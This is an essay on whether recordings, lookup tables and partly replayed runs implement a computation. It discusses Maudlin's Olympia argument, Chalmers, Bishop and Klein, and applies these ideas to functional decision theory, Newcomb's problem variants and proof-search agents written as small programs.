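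The live comparer has 16 rules. Nine give the difference for each possible offer. The difference can be anything from −2 to 2, so five more rules determine whether it is positive. The last two turn "positive" into B and "not positive" into A. A run on (2,3) uses three of the 16 rules. The recording reproduces the results of those three, but it fails the condition, because a difference of −1 would still be followed by "positive".

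The condition is still too weak if the automaton's states have no parts. Chalmers considers a machine that works out whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. A much simpler machine that outputs zero at once would count as implementing it, provided the simpler machine also kept a list of its inputs and had a dial with enough settings. The list gives the simpler machine a different physical state for every history of inputs, and with enough different states a suitable mapping always exists. By the same reasoning, a giant lookup table might implement any automaton with the same inputs and outputs.

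He therefore treats a state as a combination of parts, each of which has its own region of the physical system and can vary separately. The comparer's payments, difference and sign would be three such parts. The nine-line sheet and Corbin's scrambled table of whole states both fail this stricter test because neither has a separate part for the difference.

Chalmers admits that some false implementations would still meet his definition. They would have to be enormous. One with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. He thinks a better definition would exclude them, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule. Olympia might well fail that requirement, since its states are sometimes positions of an armature and sometimes states of a clockwork machine.

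Standish reports a related objection by the philosopher Colin Klein, who classes Olympia as an oracle machine, a more powerful device that can draw on ready-made answers. Klein says that consciousness was never supposed to depend on such computation. If Olympia does not run Klara's program, sufficiency does not apply to it and the contradiction disappears.

### Deleting the parts that a run does not use

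A similar problem arises for ordinary machines that are built nothing like Olympia. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) imagines a robot, R1, whose program meets Chalmers's condition and which supposedly has experiences. R1 looks at a red square throughout and keeps reporting its colour. An engineer deletes the branches that the program does not take, one at a time, until a single path remains.

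If the alternatives mattered to experience, the robot's experience of red would have to stop or change at some point in the series. But each robot differs from the one before it only in lacking a sequence of states that neither robot enters, and Bishop finds it implausible that this could make a difference. He treats the final robot as equivalent to a second one, R2, that gets its states by Putnam's method of relabelling some unrelated physical process. He concludes that if R1 has experiences, so does every open physical system. He takes this to refute functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised.

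The argument uses Putnam's relabelling, but Maudlin's does not. In *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Klein points out that Maudlin instead assumes that suitable conditions on alternatives are enough to rule out the claim that every complex object implements every automaton. Rejecting Putnam's argument therefore would not affect Maudlin's.

An engineer could do the same to the comparer. With the offer fixed at (2,3), 13 of the 16 rules never operate. If she deletes only those, the comparer still outputs B on (2,3), but it would stop if the difference were −1, because it would have no rule for that value. If she also removes the test for a positive difference and wires the comparer to continue without it, it will output B whatever the difference is, much as the tape does.

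Bishop needs the more drastic change because he replaces each branching step with a fixed one. This removes more than unused parts, since the comparer did test the difference when it ran on (2,3). Someone could agree that the 13 idle rules contribute nothing to that run and still object to losing the test. Going from the clockwork robot to the relabelled process takes a further step, because each of the robot's states still causes the next through the robot's own mechanism, whereas Putnam's labels impose no such connection.

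Chalmers objected that R1 responds to its input and R2 does not. Bishop answers with a case in which R1's camera link is damaged, so the memory holding the image always contains a red square. The robot now reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program and the data it reads are unchanged, so its experience should be the same. This is persuasive about input alternatives measured at the camera, but it doesn't cover internal alternatives, because the program would still report blue if somebody put a blue square in the memory.

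Deletion's effect on what a system computes is less puzzling. If the engineer deletes the rule for (3,1), the comparer no longer computes its function on all nine offers, even though its run on (2,3) is unchanged. Likewise, a calculator with a broken 7 key is a worse calculator even while somebody is using it to add 2 and 3.

### A single calculation or a whole program

Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* (1993) rejects Maudlin's conclusion on similar grounds. She imagines a machine of tanks and hoses that multiplies whole numbers by changing water levels. It happens to receive only problems in which one number is zero, so it only ever drains tanks, and the equipment for other problems stands idle. By Maudlin's reasoning, the idle equipment cannot affect whether the machine is multiplying, yet without it the machine computes only a constant function. Since nobody would conclude that multiplication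 is not computational, she thinks something must be wrong with the reasoning.

In her view, Maudlin confuses performing a particular calculation with running a program. The calculation depends only on what physically happens at the time, while running the program also depends on what the machine would have done with other numbers. So the idle tanks matter to whether the machine runs a multiplication program, but not to whether it multiplies these two numbers.

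This works well for programs. As Standish notes, a program that applies "or" to two values and one that applies "and" reach the same result whenever the values are the same. If both values are true, the result doesn't show which program the machine was running. To tell, we have to know what the machine would have done if one value had been true and the other false.

It is less successful as a defence of computational theories of consciousness. Hardcastle says that having a particular experience is just producing the right output for the input received. She accepts that Maudlin's simple device therefore has the experience, although it is not a conscious system and runs no consciousness program. She says the same of leaves that the wind happens to blow into the pattern of her brain state. Her view avoids the contradiction by giving up necessity, the condition Maudlin thought a computational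 theory most needed after sufficiency.

Her account of a particular calculation is also too permissive when applied to recordings. If producing the right output were enough, the tape would compare 2 with 3 every time it played, and so would a rubber stamp that prints B.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to say more about the particular calculation by appealing to dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way under given conditions, as glass tends to break when struck. On his account, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. Structure outside that material isn't needed, so a system can implement a program on some inputs and not on others.

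On this account, the comparer would still compute on (2,3) with its 13 idle rules deleted. The part that tests the difference works as before, and the account doesn't depend on what would happen with offers that never arrive. The account also explains why the metal in the spare Klaras seems irrelevant, since it lies outside the parts that are at work. The tape would presumably not count as computing, because the "1" on it has no tendency to bring about "positive".

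Gary Bartlett argued in a 2012 reply that Klein's proposal does not rescue computational theories of experience. One difficulty is that a part's disposition depends on what the part would do in other conditions. Suppose the part that tests the difference contains a tiny catch that would jam it if the difference were negative. On (2,3) the catch never moves. If the catch removes the disposition, an idle object again determines whether the system computes, on a smaller scale. If it doesn't, Klein needs a reason to ignore the idle catch that would not also let a tape count as computing. Accepting that the catch removes the disposition is harmless for someone interested only in computing. Klein's suggestion that a system may implement a program on some inputs and not others also remains useful, because it describes partial tables and damaged calculators better than a single verdict on the whole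 machine would.

### Runs that are partly replayed

A run can also be part computation and part replay. Suppose the comparer works out the difference as usual, but a strip of tape replaces the live test and supplies "positive", which the comparer then turns into B. On (2,3), every state is correct. If the offer had been (3,1), the comparer would have found a difference of −2, but the tape would still have supplied "positive" and the output would still have been B.

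The effect depends on which step the tape supplies. The table compares several arrangements, all with a tape made on (2,3). The middle columns show how many rules each arrangement would follow if put in the relevant state.

| Arrangement | Difference rules (of 9) | Sign rules (of 5) | Output rules (of 2) | Offers answered correctly (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live comparer | 9 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Tape supplies the difference | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
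| Tape supplies the sign | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tape supplies the output | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Whole recording | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Backed-up recording | 9 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Recording with a comparer waiting at every step | 9 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

For the backed-up recording, the difference column assumes that each offer arrives at the start, and the next two columns assume that somebody changes the state while the tape plays.

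When the tape supplies only the output, the arrangement follows 15 of the 16 rules and still gives B for every offer. The backed-up recording follows only 12 but answers every offer correctly. So the number of rules a system follows doesn't reliably show whether it would respond to the agent's circumstances. In a simple chain like the comparer, one replayed step is enough to stop the offer from affecting the output, but in a network with many routes from input to output, it might block only some of them.

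A replay can also run alongside the live process without replacing it. In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, Muhlestein (2013) describes a grid of cells that signal to their neighbours by light and could emulate a brain. Normally, a cell that is on gives out four times the light its neighbours need to detect it. When a projector replays a recorded run onto the grid, the cell gives out only twice the necessary amount and the projector supplies an equal amount. The total is unchanged, and nobody can say which light carried the signal. Muhlestein concludes that the line between a computation and its recording can be blurred as much as we like, and that a purely computational account of consciousness is unsatisfactory.

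We cannot tell from the light alone whether the grid is computing or replaying, but we can ask what would have happened if a cell had been off. Without the projector, its neighbours would have received no light from that cell, but with the projector running they would still have received twice the light they needed. Wherever the projector shines, then, whether a cell is on or off no longer makes a difference to its neighbours, even though the cells go on working and the total light stays the same.

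### What a theory of choice needs

Maudlin's contradiction needs the premise that an experience depends only on actual activity. A theory of choice built on counterfactuals doesn't need a matching premise, because it has to compare options that the agent will not take. Suppose an agent has two buttons and somebody has cut the wire behind the left one. If she presses the right one, the cut changes nothing that happens, because no current would have passed through the left wire anyway. But the cut still changes what pressing the left button would have been worth. Similarly, a piece of metal that touches nothing can change what Olympia would do on another tape, so an agent who might deal with Olympia on that tape has a reason to care about the metal.

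So the conflict should not arise in the same form when the question is whether a system is an instance of a decision procedure. This is an inference from Maudlin's argument, since he does not discuss theories of choice. We can test it by replacing "has a toothache" with "is an instance of the agent's procedure". Sufficiency then means that anything running the procedure is an instance, and necessity means that an instance must be doing some nontrivial computing. Neither claim is surprising. The supervenience thesis would imply that an idle part can never affect whether a system is an instance. If an instance is partly defined by what it would do, we have no reason to accept that thesis, and without it there is no contradiction.

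Maudlin anticipates a move of this kind. A defender of computational theories might give up on consciousness and apply them only to capacities such as intelligence, which plausibly depend on what a system would do. Maudlin replies that capacities show themselves in particular acts. The defender would have to say that Olympia solves a problem intelligently with no metal between the gears but stupidly with the metal in place, even though it makes the same movements, which seems absurd.

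The same could be said of deciding. If a decision is an event that is complete at the time it occurs, as a toothache is, it seems absurd that the metal could turn a decision into a mere sequence of movements. The inference therefore holds only if calling something an instance describes both what it is doing and what it would do. This is compatible with FDT, whose formula does not depend on whether a decision is taking place in each system. An agent who wonders whether her present thinking is a replay may find it harder to accept.

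Consciousness could also matter through the agent's values. If she cares whether Olympia has a toothache, she has to take a view on Maudlin's problem before she can say how good an outcome is. This question is about her utility function, and a follower of CDT would face it too. In an article about whether silicon systems could be conscious, Kersten and a co-author argue that several recently proposed conditions on implementation confuse intuitions about computing in general with intuitions about consciousness. If we keep the two apart, we can say that the metal matters to what Olympia computes without saying that it matters to what Olympia feels.

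This is of only limited help with the bystander's offer. Suppose the system in the next room is the recording with a comparer on standby at every step, and the bonus of 10 still depends on whether it outputs A on (2,3). The comparers meet Chalmers's condition by providing for other offers and altered states. But the bonus depends on an output alternative, which is what the system would do on (2,3) itself if the agent's decision function gave A there. As long as the tape matches what the sensors are set to detect, the comparers stay idle and the tape supplies the letter. Whether that letter would have been different depends on how it got onto the tape.

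## How a recording or table can depend on a function it does not compute

A letter on a tape can depend on a calculation even though the tape does no calculating. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a scribe who watches a calculator in Paris and writes down whatever it shows. She does no arithmetic and may not know how. But if the calculator had shown a different number, she would have written that number instead, so her note causally depends on its output. On their account, the note also subjunctively depends on the output, because causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence.

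Their definition doesn't quite cover her, because it concerns two systems that compute the same function and she computes nothing. So it must describe only one of the ways dependence can arise.

FDT needs this wider relation of dependence even in Newcomb's problem. The opaque box computes nothing, but whether it holds a million dollars depends on what the predictor did after modelling the agent. If the agent treated only systems that compute or model her function as depending on it, she would include the predictor's model of her but not the money, and she would have no reason to take only the opaque box. The money depends on the model in the same way that the scribe's note depends on the calculator.

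Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a written table of this kind. In their version of an old story, Death has an appointment book that lists people, days and places, and anyone who is at their listed place on the listed day dies. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow, and she can stay or spend $1,000 on fleeing to Aleppo. The book is based on a perfect prediction of her decision. An agent who follows FDT stays, because when she supposes that she flees, she also supposes that the book lists Aleppo, where she would die $1,000 poorer. An agent who follows CDT treats the entry as fixed. If she expects to stay, she thinks she would survive in Aleppo, but once she expects to flee, she thinks she would survive in Damascus.

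### From the function to the replay

The same reasoning applies to the tape of the comparer's run on (2,3). We can draw what depends on what:

```
                             /--> earlier live run --> recording --> replay
decision function on (2,3) --
                             \--> present live run --> present choice
```

The arrows leaving the function represent logical dependence. Both runs end in B because both work out which payment is larger, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes such agreement as holding "for logical rather than causal reasons". The other arrows represent ordinary causes, such as a machine storing a letter and somebody pressing a button. No arrow leads from the present choice to the recording, so someone who follows CDT ignores the recording.

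An agent who follows FDT supposes that the function outputs A and recomputes everything that depends on that output. Under this supposition, the earlier run ends in A, the recording contains A, and the replay ends in A. She changes "all and only those things that subjunctively depend on the output", including the recording, without believing that a signal travels back to yesterday.

This answers the question about the bystander's bonus of 10 when the tape is in the next room. The tape's letter decides the bonus and varies with the function's output, so A is worth 12 and B is worth 3. This holds even though the replay does not respond to different offers and would end in B if somebody put the offer (3,1) in front of it.

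By contrast, a clerk who uses the chance table gives the right letter for every offer, but the table does not depend on the function. The coin for the line (2,3) would have come up tails whatever the function's value there.

| System in the next room | Does its output vary with the offer? | Its output on (2,3) if the function gave A there |
|---|---|---|
| Another live comparer | Yes | A |
| Compiled table | Yes | A |
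| Recording of the run on (2,3) | No | A |
| Chance table | Yes | B |
| Rubber stamp that prints B | No | B |

Trying different offers fills in the middle column but not the last one, because the function stays the same in every trial. The recording and the rubber stamp behave identically in all the trials, but A is worth 12 when the recording is next door and 2 when the stamp is.

A system can also depend on the function without agreeing with it. Suppose a contrary scribe watches the comparer and always writes the other letter. If the function gives B, she writes A and the agent gets 3 + 10 = 13. If it gives A, she writes B and the agent gets 2. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a critic of FDT, describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. He thinks there is no fact about whether the two run the same algorithm. *Pragmatic FDT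 and predictors as game theory*, a post that tries to defend FDT against such objections, treats the two calculators as equivalent because a simple relabelling turns either one's outputs into the other's. We don't need to decide whether the scribe and the comparer run the same algorithm, because her letter changes whenever the function's output does, and that is enough to settle which output gives the agent more.

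### Coins and alien calculators

It is harder to explain why the chance table doesn't depend on the function when a calculator built by aliens does. The table's nine letters are right only by coincidence, just as the two pink calculators in Yudkowsky and Soares's example share a colour only by coincidence. But neither calculator computes its colour, whereas the chance table matches the comparer in its answers. Like a comparer built by aliens, the table has no causal link to the agent and gives the right letter on all nine offers.

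An alien comparer and the chance table differ when the range of inputs grows. If each payment can also be 4, there are 16 offers, seven of them new. The alien comparer answers all seven correctly, while extending the chance table with more coin tosses has a 1 in 128 chance of getting all seven right. This is good evidence that the two systems work differently, but it can't be the whole explanation. The bonus depends on (2,3), which is not a new offer, and a table that already covers every possible offer cannot fail on a new one.

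A better test is whether the system has to malfunction to disagree with the function. Suppose the function gives B on (2,3) and the alien comparer outputs A. Then the comparer must have subtracted wrongly, mistaken a positive difference for a negative one, or converted "positive" to the wrong letter. The chance table can disagree with the function without any malfunction, because somebody writes A whenever the coin lands heads.

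The test also gives the right result for the tape. We can keep the tape's letter fixed while the function's output changes only by imagining that the earlier run or the recorder failed. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about CDT. When a CDT follower who has taken both boxes supposes that she had taken one, she keeps the contents of the opaque box fixed, and so imagines that a perfect predictor made a mistake at exactly that moment.

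The coin and the comparer both obey the laws of physics. Given its height and spin, the coin could no more have landed heads than the comparer could have output A. They differ because the comparer's output follows from states that stand for 2, 3 and 1, through steps that compare them, while nothing about the coin's height or spin represents the payments or the difference between them. The test therefore relies on an account of computing, such as Chalmers's conditions. The run that produced the tape's letter must meet those conditions, but the tape itself need not.

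Others will object that functions don't make anything happen. The parts of a machine move, and afterwards we choose a function that describes how they moved. If so, no arrow leads from mathematics to any machine. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they treat the function as a separate object only to simplify the exposition. This objection is a smaller problem for the tape than for the alien calculator. The agent's earlier and present runs come from the same brain, so someone who rejects arrows from mathematics could replace the function in the diagram with a lasting physical feature of the agent that shaped both runs, but the aliens share no such feature with her.

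In the examples so far, some system ran the procedure before its answer reached the tape or table. A predictor might instead prove what the agent will choose without running her procedure. This matters for formal theories that involve searching for such proofs.

### Tracing a table to its source

Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) is about consciousness, but it also asks where giant lookup tables (GLUTs) come from. The GAZP, or generalized anti-zombie principle, is directed against the idea of philosophical zombies, beings that behave just like people but have no experience. A body controlled by a table of a human brain's responses seems to be a zombie, since it talks about its inner life while a simple device looks up its words.

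Yudkowsky adapts a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father, in which they traced energy back to its source. A toy moves because its spring is wound up, a boy wound the spring using energy from food, and the food grew because the sun shone. Yudkowsky traces improbability instead. Very few possible tables match a human brain, so something must explain the match in any table that does.

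If an engineer computed the table from a description of a brain, that computation explains the table's answers. Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, which produces speech about consciousness only because it transmits the words of a person at the other end. McDermott's example, in which crowds of actors record Aunt Bertha's replies in advance, supports much the same conclusion.

A philosopher might answer that a random process produced the table. If it produced a vast number of tables and somebody picked out the one that resembled a human, the source is whatever did the picking. The philosopher might instead suppose that somebody draws the right table by pure luck. Yudkowsky first replies that the improbability then comes from the philosopher, who searched the space of possible tables by specifying this one. He then accepts that such a draw could happen and says he thinks the table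 would not be conscious. A commenter on the essay replied that he had no difficulty with a conscious lookup table.

An agent who follows FDT can use this method without settling that disagreement about where the consciousness is, or whether there is any. She only needs to know whether a table can be traced back to her decision function. The compiled table can be, but the chance table traces back only to a coin.

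Selection is a less obvious case. Suppose an engineer fills in sheet after sheet by tossing coins, checks each one against the live comparer, and keeps the first that matches on all nine offers. She will need 512 sheets on average. The comparer never supplied a letter. But if the function had given A on (2,3), she would have thrown this sheet away and kept a different one with A on that line. The ink on this sheet would have been the same, and another sheet would have been in the next room. Since the bonus depends on whatever is in the next room, A is worth 12 here too. (When somebody selects boxes to match an agent, it also matters whether she could be one of the boxes.)

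A table's size is weaker evidence of how it was made when the table lists a few decisions than it is in *GAZP vs. GLUT*. A table of a whole brain's responses could not realistically arise by luck, but a sheet with nine letters could. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that an engineer compiled the sheet next door and a 99% chance that somebody tossed coins. She may check any line except (2,3). If she checks one line and it is correct, the 1% rises only to about 2%. If she checks all eight and they are correct, it rises to about 72%, because a coin-tossed sheet would pass all eight checks only once in 256 times.

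Those figures can change which output is best. If the sheet is compiled, A is worth 12 and B is worth 3. If somebody tossed coins, the line she hasn't seen has an even chance of reading A whatever her function outputs. This adds an expected bonus of 5 to either output, so A is worth 7 and B is worth 8. If the probability that the sheet is compiled is q, A is worth 12q + 7(1 − q) and B is worth 3q + 8(1 − q), so A is better when q is above 10%. B is therefore better after one correct line, and A is better after eight. The eight lines don't directly show the letter for (2,3), but they are evidence of how that letter was produced.

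*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* puts more weight on testing. Its agent first works out what CDT recommends, then looks for systems whose inputs and outputs she can map onto her own. She tests each system by feeding it many different inputs and trying to make it disagree with her. She departs from CDT only if treating a match as real would give her a better outcome. The chance table would pass this test on all nine offers, but the bare recording would fail on six. The post allows matches that cover only the part of the function that affects the decision, so the recording could still qualify by matching on (2,3) alone, but so could the rubber stamp.

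The post therefore requires more than matching outputs. It describes a predictor who looks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking two boxes, and says the agent should take both boxes unless she has seen the gene change with her decision. That requirement is sensible, but a finished table cannot meet it. If the engineer changes the comparer's rule now, the compiled sheet and the chance sheet both keep their old letters. To tell the sheets apart, the engineer has to look at their history or repeat the process that produced them.

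Yudkowsky himself makes a connection with choice at the end of the essay. He says that people who expect an arbitrarily built AI to behave morally should explain how its designers picked it from the huge space of possible designs, and he suggests calling the principle "Follow-The-Decision-Information". He is discussing good behaviour, but the same question about where a choice came from applies to a sheet of letters.

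### Newcomb's problem with four predictors

We can compare the three decision theories by changing only how the predictor gets her answer. In each version she ends up with a slip of paper that reads "one" or "two". An assistant fills the opaque box if the slip reads "one" and leaves it empty otherwise, except that he does the reverse 1% of the time. The agent doesn't see the slip.

The simulating predictor runs the agent's decision procedure on the problem and copies the result. The predictor with a compiled table ran the procedure on every possible problem last year and now looks up the result for this one. The predictor with a tape recorded the agent facing exactly the same problem yesterday. The agent then took a drug that erased her memory of the episode, so her beliefs, goals and observations are the same today. The last predictor has a table filled in by tossing a fair coin for each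 line.

An arrow leads from the decision function to the slip in all three cases, the simulation, the compiled table and the tape, so FDT gives the same values as in the original problem, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two.

With the chance table, the box has a 50% chance of being full whatever the function outputs. Taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, so an agent who follows FDT takes both. If the line set by the coin toss turns out to match her choice, it does so by luck.

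| How the predictor gets her answer | FDT | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Compiled table | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Tape of the same problem | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Chance table | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes, unless she has evidence of a match |

A follower of CDT always takes both boxes, whether the slip came from a simulation of her or from a coin flip, because the assistant has already acted.

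EDT agrees with FDT about the first three predictors, with the same expected values. (Yudkowsky and Soares give EDT's value for taking one box as $999,000, apparently in error, since 99% of a million dollars is $990,000.) EDT's recommendation for the chance table depends on what else the agent believes. If she knows only that somebody tossed a fair coin, her choice is no evidence about the slip, and she takes both boxes. But if a truthful bystander who knows both the slip and what she is going to do tells her that they match, taking one box becomes evidence that "one" is written on the slip. EDT then values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000.

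An agent who follows FDT still takes both boxes when she hears the bystander's remark. He would have kept quiet if the slip and her choice had differed, so his remark depends partly on her function, but the money doesn't. She refuses to pay the termite blackmailer for the same reason. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent is warned that, by pure coincidence, she takes $100 instead of $1 only when a cosmic ray has hit her and she needs a $1,000 check-up. They say that followers of CDT and FDT would ignore the coincidence and take the $100, while a follower of EDT who believed the warning would take the $1.

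The agent may not know which predictor she is facing. Suppose the table was compiled from her own function with probability q and came from coin tosses with probability 1 − q. Taking one box gains her $979,000 over taking two in the first case and loses her $1,000 in the second, so taking one box is better even if q is small, as long as it is greater than 1 in 980.

Dependence can also survive a great deal of bad copying. Suppose the letter on the tape passes through a chain of copyists before it reaches an assistant who makes no mistakes, and each copyist writes the wrong answer 1% of the time. Mistakes can cancel out, so after n copyists the slip is correct with probability

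```
r  =  (1 + 0.98^n) / 2
```

Taking one box is worth r × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. With n copyists, one box is better while 0.98^n is greater than 0.001, which allows for up to 341 copyists. None of them computes the function, and after 341 copies the slip is barely more accurate than a coin toss, but its remaining dependence on the function is still worth more than the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes.

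*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* quotes an objection by MacAskill, who imagines making a predictor gradually more sophisticated. He argues that at some point she stops merely passing along a causal process and starts running the right sort of algorithm, and FDT suddenly switches from recommending two boxes to recommending one. But the tape is only a link in a causal process, and FDT still recommends taking one box. Its recommendation depends on whether the process began with the agent's decision function.

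The post's example of a crude predictor, who predicts that Scots will take one box and the English two regardless of how anybody reasons, shows the same thing. Even if most Scots do take one box, a Scot who follows FDT should take both, because her decision could not have changed her nationality. The copyists do produce a sudden switch between 341 and 342, but at that point the two options are worth almost exactly the same.

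### Replaying the choice she is making now

CDT's answer changes if the tape contains the agent's present choice. Suppose a machine records her as she chooses today. The assistant then plays the tape and fills or empties the box accordingly, with the same 1% error rate, before she opens it. Her act now causes what is on the tape, which causes what is in the box. A follower of CDT calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, so all three theories agree. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theories always agree when the agent's act causes every correlation between that act and anything else.

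*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* considers a predictor who waits until the agent has chosen, then simulates her and fills the box to match. A follower of CDT still takes both boxes, because her choice doesn't cause the simulation's result, so her reason doesn't depend on the order of events. According to the post, she expects the simulation to give the same answer whether it runs before or after she chooses, but she doesn't treat that answer as linked to her choice in either case.

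A simulation that runs after the choice, a tape of yesterday's choice and a tape of today's choice could all put the same word on the slip. Under CDT, the agent can affect only the tape of today's choice. FDT treats all three alike because they all depend on the function. If the assistant might play either tape, a CDT agent takes one box when the chance of today's tape being played is greater than 1 in 980. An FDT agent switches between a compiled table and a chance table at the same threshold.

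The post regards CDT's position as untenable, citing a case from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) in which a follower of CDT facing a reliable predictor willingly accepts a bet she should expect to lose. A causal theorist can still maintain that her reasoning about the later simulation is correct, since the simulation would have given the same answer even if an accident had made her hand reach for the other box.

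### Tapes of a different input

Problems rarely repeat exactly. An agent who remembers yesterday's game has a different input today, even if nothing else has changed. Defenders of FDT have disagreed about predictors who rely on records of earlier games.

Suppose the predictor has watched the agent's last 100 games and fills the box if she took one box in more than 50 of them. On one view, this prediction falls outside Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the predictor neither runs the agent's function nor knows what it is. Supporters of this view would widen the definition to include any prediction based on a correlation that would hold whatever source code somebody gave the agent. On the other view, the definition already covers the case, because the agent's function produced all 100 choices and those choices caused the prediction. If the function outputs "one", she took one box in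 every game and now gets $1,000,000, and if it outputs "two", she took both every time and gets $1,000.

The second view is right if every game presents the same input. The predictor is then like a scribe with 100 notes about one calculation. But its supporters also point out that an agent who keeps meeting this predictor can do better by taking one box slightly more than half the time. If she does so in 51 games out of every 100, following a repeating schedule, the box is always full and she averages

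```
0.51 × $1,000,000  +  0.49 × $1,001,000  =  $1,000,490
```

She has to know which game she is playing to follow the schedule, so her input differs from game to game, and her function's output may differ too. The other side replies that an agent who is free to change her strategy shouldn't treat the prediction as depending on her present choice.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because FDT's formula uses a separate variable for the function's output on each input. In Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis of the version with two transparent boxes, the agent sets her output for seeing a full box and keeps a fixed probability for what she would do on seeing an empty one. Similarly, an agent who remembers 100 games sets only her output for the input that includes those memories. Her earlier choices are separate variables, so unless the graph links them to today's output, the contents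 of the box don't vary with that output and she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she chooses a whole policy, including her answers in the earlier games, so she can choose a schedule like the one above.

Some differences between inputs clearly don't matter. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* treats every way of typing 2 + 2 into a calculator as the same input, whatever else the user is doing at the time. Likewise, if somebody repainted the room between yesterday's game and today's, and the agent's reasoning ignores wall colour, yesterday's tape still records the same problem for her purposes.

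A difference that her reasoning does use is harder to handle. Suppose the tape next door comes from a run on (1,3), today's offer is (2,3), and the bystander will pay the bonus of 10 if the tape ends in A. The comparer's rule gives B on both offers. A's value today depends on what the function would have given on (1,3) if it had given A on (2,3). If we change only its output on (2,3), the tape still ends in B, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 3. If we imagine instead that the comparer picked the smaller payment, both outputs become A, so A is worth 12. If we imagine that it picked B only when B paid at least 2 more than A, it would give A on (2,3) but still give B on (1,3), so A is worth 2.

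Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of their theory in which the agent imagines having used a different decision function. They reject it as no improvement, because she would still have to work out how the predictors of her actual function would respond. In their own theory, the agent imagines that the same procedure reached a different conclusion. They give no general method for working out what the procedure would then have concluded about other inputs. Anyone who wants to include the tape of (1,3) in the graph has to settle what the procedure would have concluded about those inputs before the formula can give an answer.

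## How formal decision theories detect the dependence

For the tape, we could draw FDT's graph by hand because we knew how the letter got there. Yudkowsky and Soares first describe an operator, "true", that would take a sentence such as "the function outputs A on (2,3)" and work out what else would be the case. They don't know how to define it, so the agent still needs a graph. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* why such a graph is hard to draw. Whoever draws it has to separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out, and recognise the same algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Even a list of perfect copies would leave out an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

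Other formal methods try to find the links instead of assuming them. The compiled table and the recording are useful tests of these methods because in both cases the calculation ends before the agent starts to choose.

### Searching for proofs

One way to do without a graph is to write the whole situation as a computer program and let the agent prove things about it. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, uses two deterministic programs. The program agent() returns an act, and world() calls agent() and returns the resulting utility. Since agent() has access to the source code of both, it can search for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of this form:

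```
if agent() = a, then world() = u
```

When the search ends, agent() returns the act with the highest u it has found. Slepnev built on updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

We can write the bystander's offer in the same way. The agent faces (2,3) and gets a bonus of 10 if the system next door outputs A. In U_live, that system is a second live run of her own program. In U_letter, it is a tape with a letter that the programmer typed in.

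```
def U_live():
    mine  = agent()
    other = agent()        # a second live run next door
    return (3 if mine == "B" else 2) + (10 if other == "A" else 0)

def U_letter():
    mine  = agent()
    other = "B"            # the letter on the tape
    return (3 if mine == "B" else 2) + (10 if other == "A" else 0)
```

For U_live, the agent supposes that agent() = "A", replaces both calls with "A" and gets 2 + 10 = 12. Supposing "B" gives 3, so she outputs A. These proofs are short because they don't require analyzing the code of agent(). For U_letter, supposing "A" gives 2 and supposing "B" gives 3, so she outputs B. Her output matches the letter, so nothing in U_letter is false. But the program has no link between the letter and agent(), so the search finds none.

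The link returns if the programmer includes yesterday's run:

```
def U_history():
    tape  = agent()        # yesterday's run
    mine  = agent()        # today's run
    other = tape           # today's replay
    return (3 if mine == "B" else 2) + (10 if other == "A" else 0)
```

The proofs now give 12 for A and 3 for B, as they did for U_live. The replay is only the line "other = tape", which computes nothing, but the letter it copies came from a call to agent().

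The same applies to a compiled table if the agent chooses a whole policy, as she does in Soares and Fallenstein's version of the search. A policy assigns one of two letters to each of the nine offers, so there are 512 policies. If the program includes the engineer compiling the sheet from agent(), the 256 policies with A on the line for (2,3) are worth 12 and the other 256 are worth 3. If the programmer types in the nine letters instead, the same two groups are worth 2 and 3. The chance table should be entered as nine typed letters, even though its letters are the same as the compiled table's.

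### Why the stored letter is special

An agent can detect that a program depends on her decision even if the program doesn't mention her by name. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs agent2(), a program that always returns what agent() returns but need not otherwise resemble it. Nesov argues that the agent should infer the dependence from the definitions of the agent and the world, because marking some links explicitly may lead her to overlook others. In the comments on his own post, Slepnev says that agent() will notice agent2() if the two provably return the same value.

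The search can't treat the letter on the tape like agent2(), even though both equal the output of agent(). A proof that agent2() = agent() can leave both values unknown. For example, an engineer can show that subtracting the payments and counting up from one to the other always lead to the same choice, without working out the choice on (2,3). However, a proof that "B" = agent() establishes what the agent chooses while she is still choosing.

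Suppose that the programmer tries to restore the link in U_letter by adding the equation as an axiom. The agent can then reason as follows:

```
1.  agent() = "B"                                   added axiom
2.  agent() ≠ "A"                                   from 1
3.  if agent() = "A", then U_letter() = 1,000,000   from 2
```

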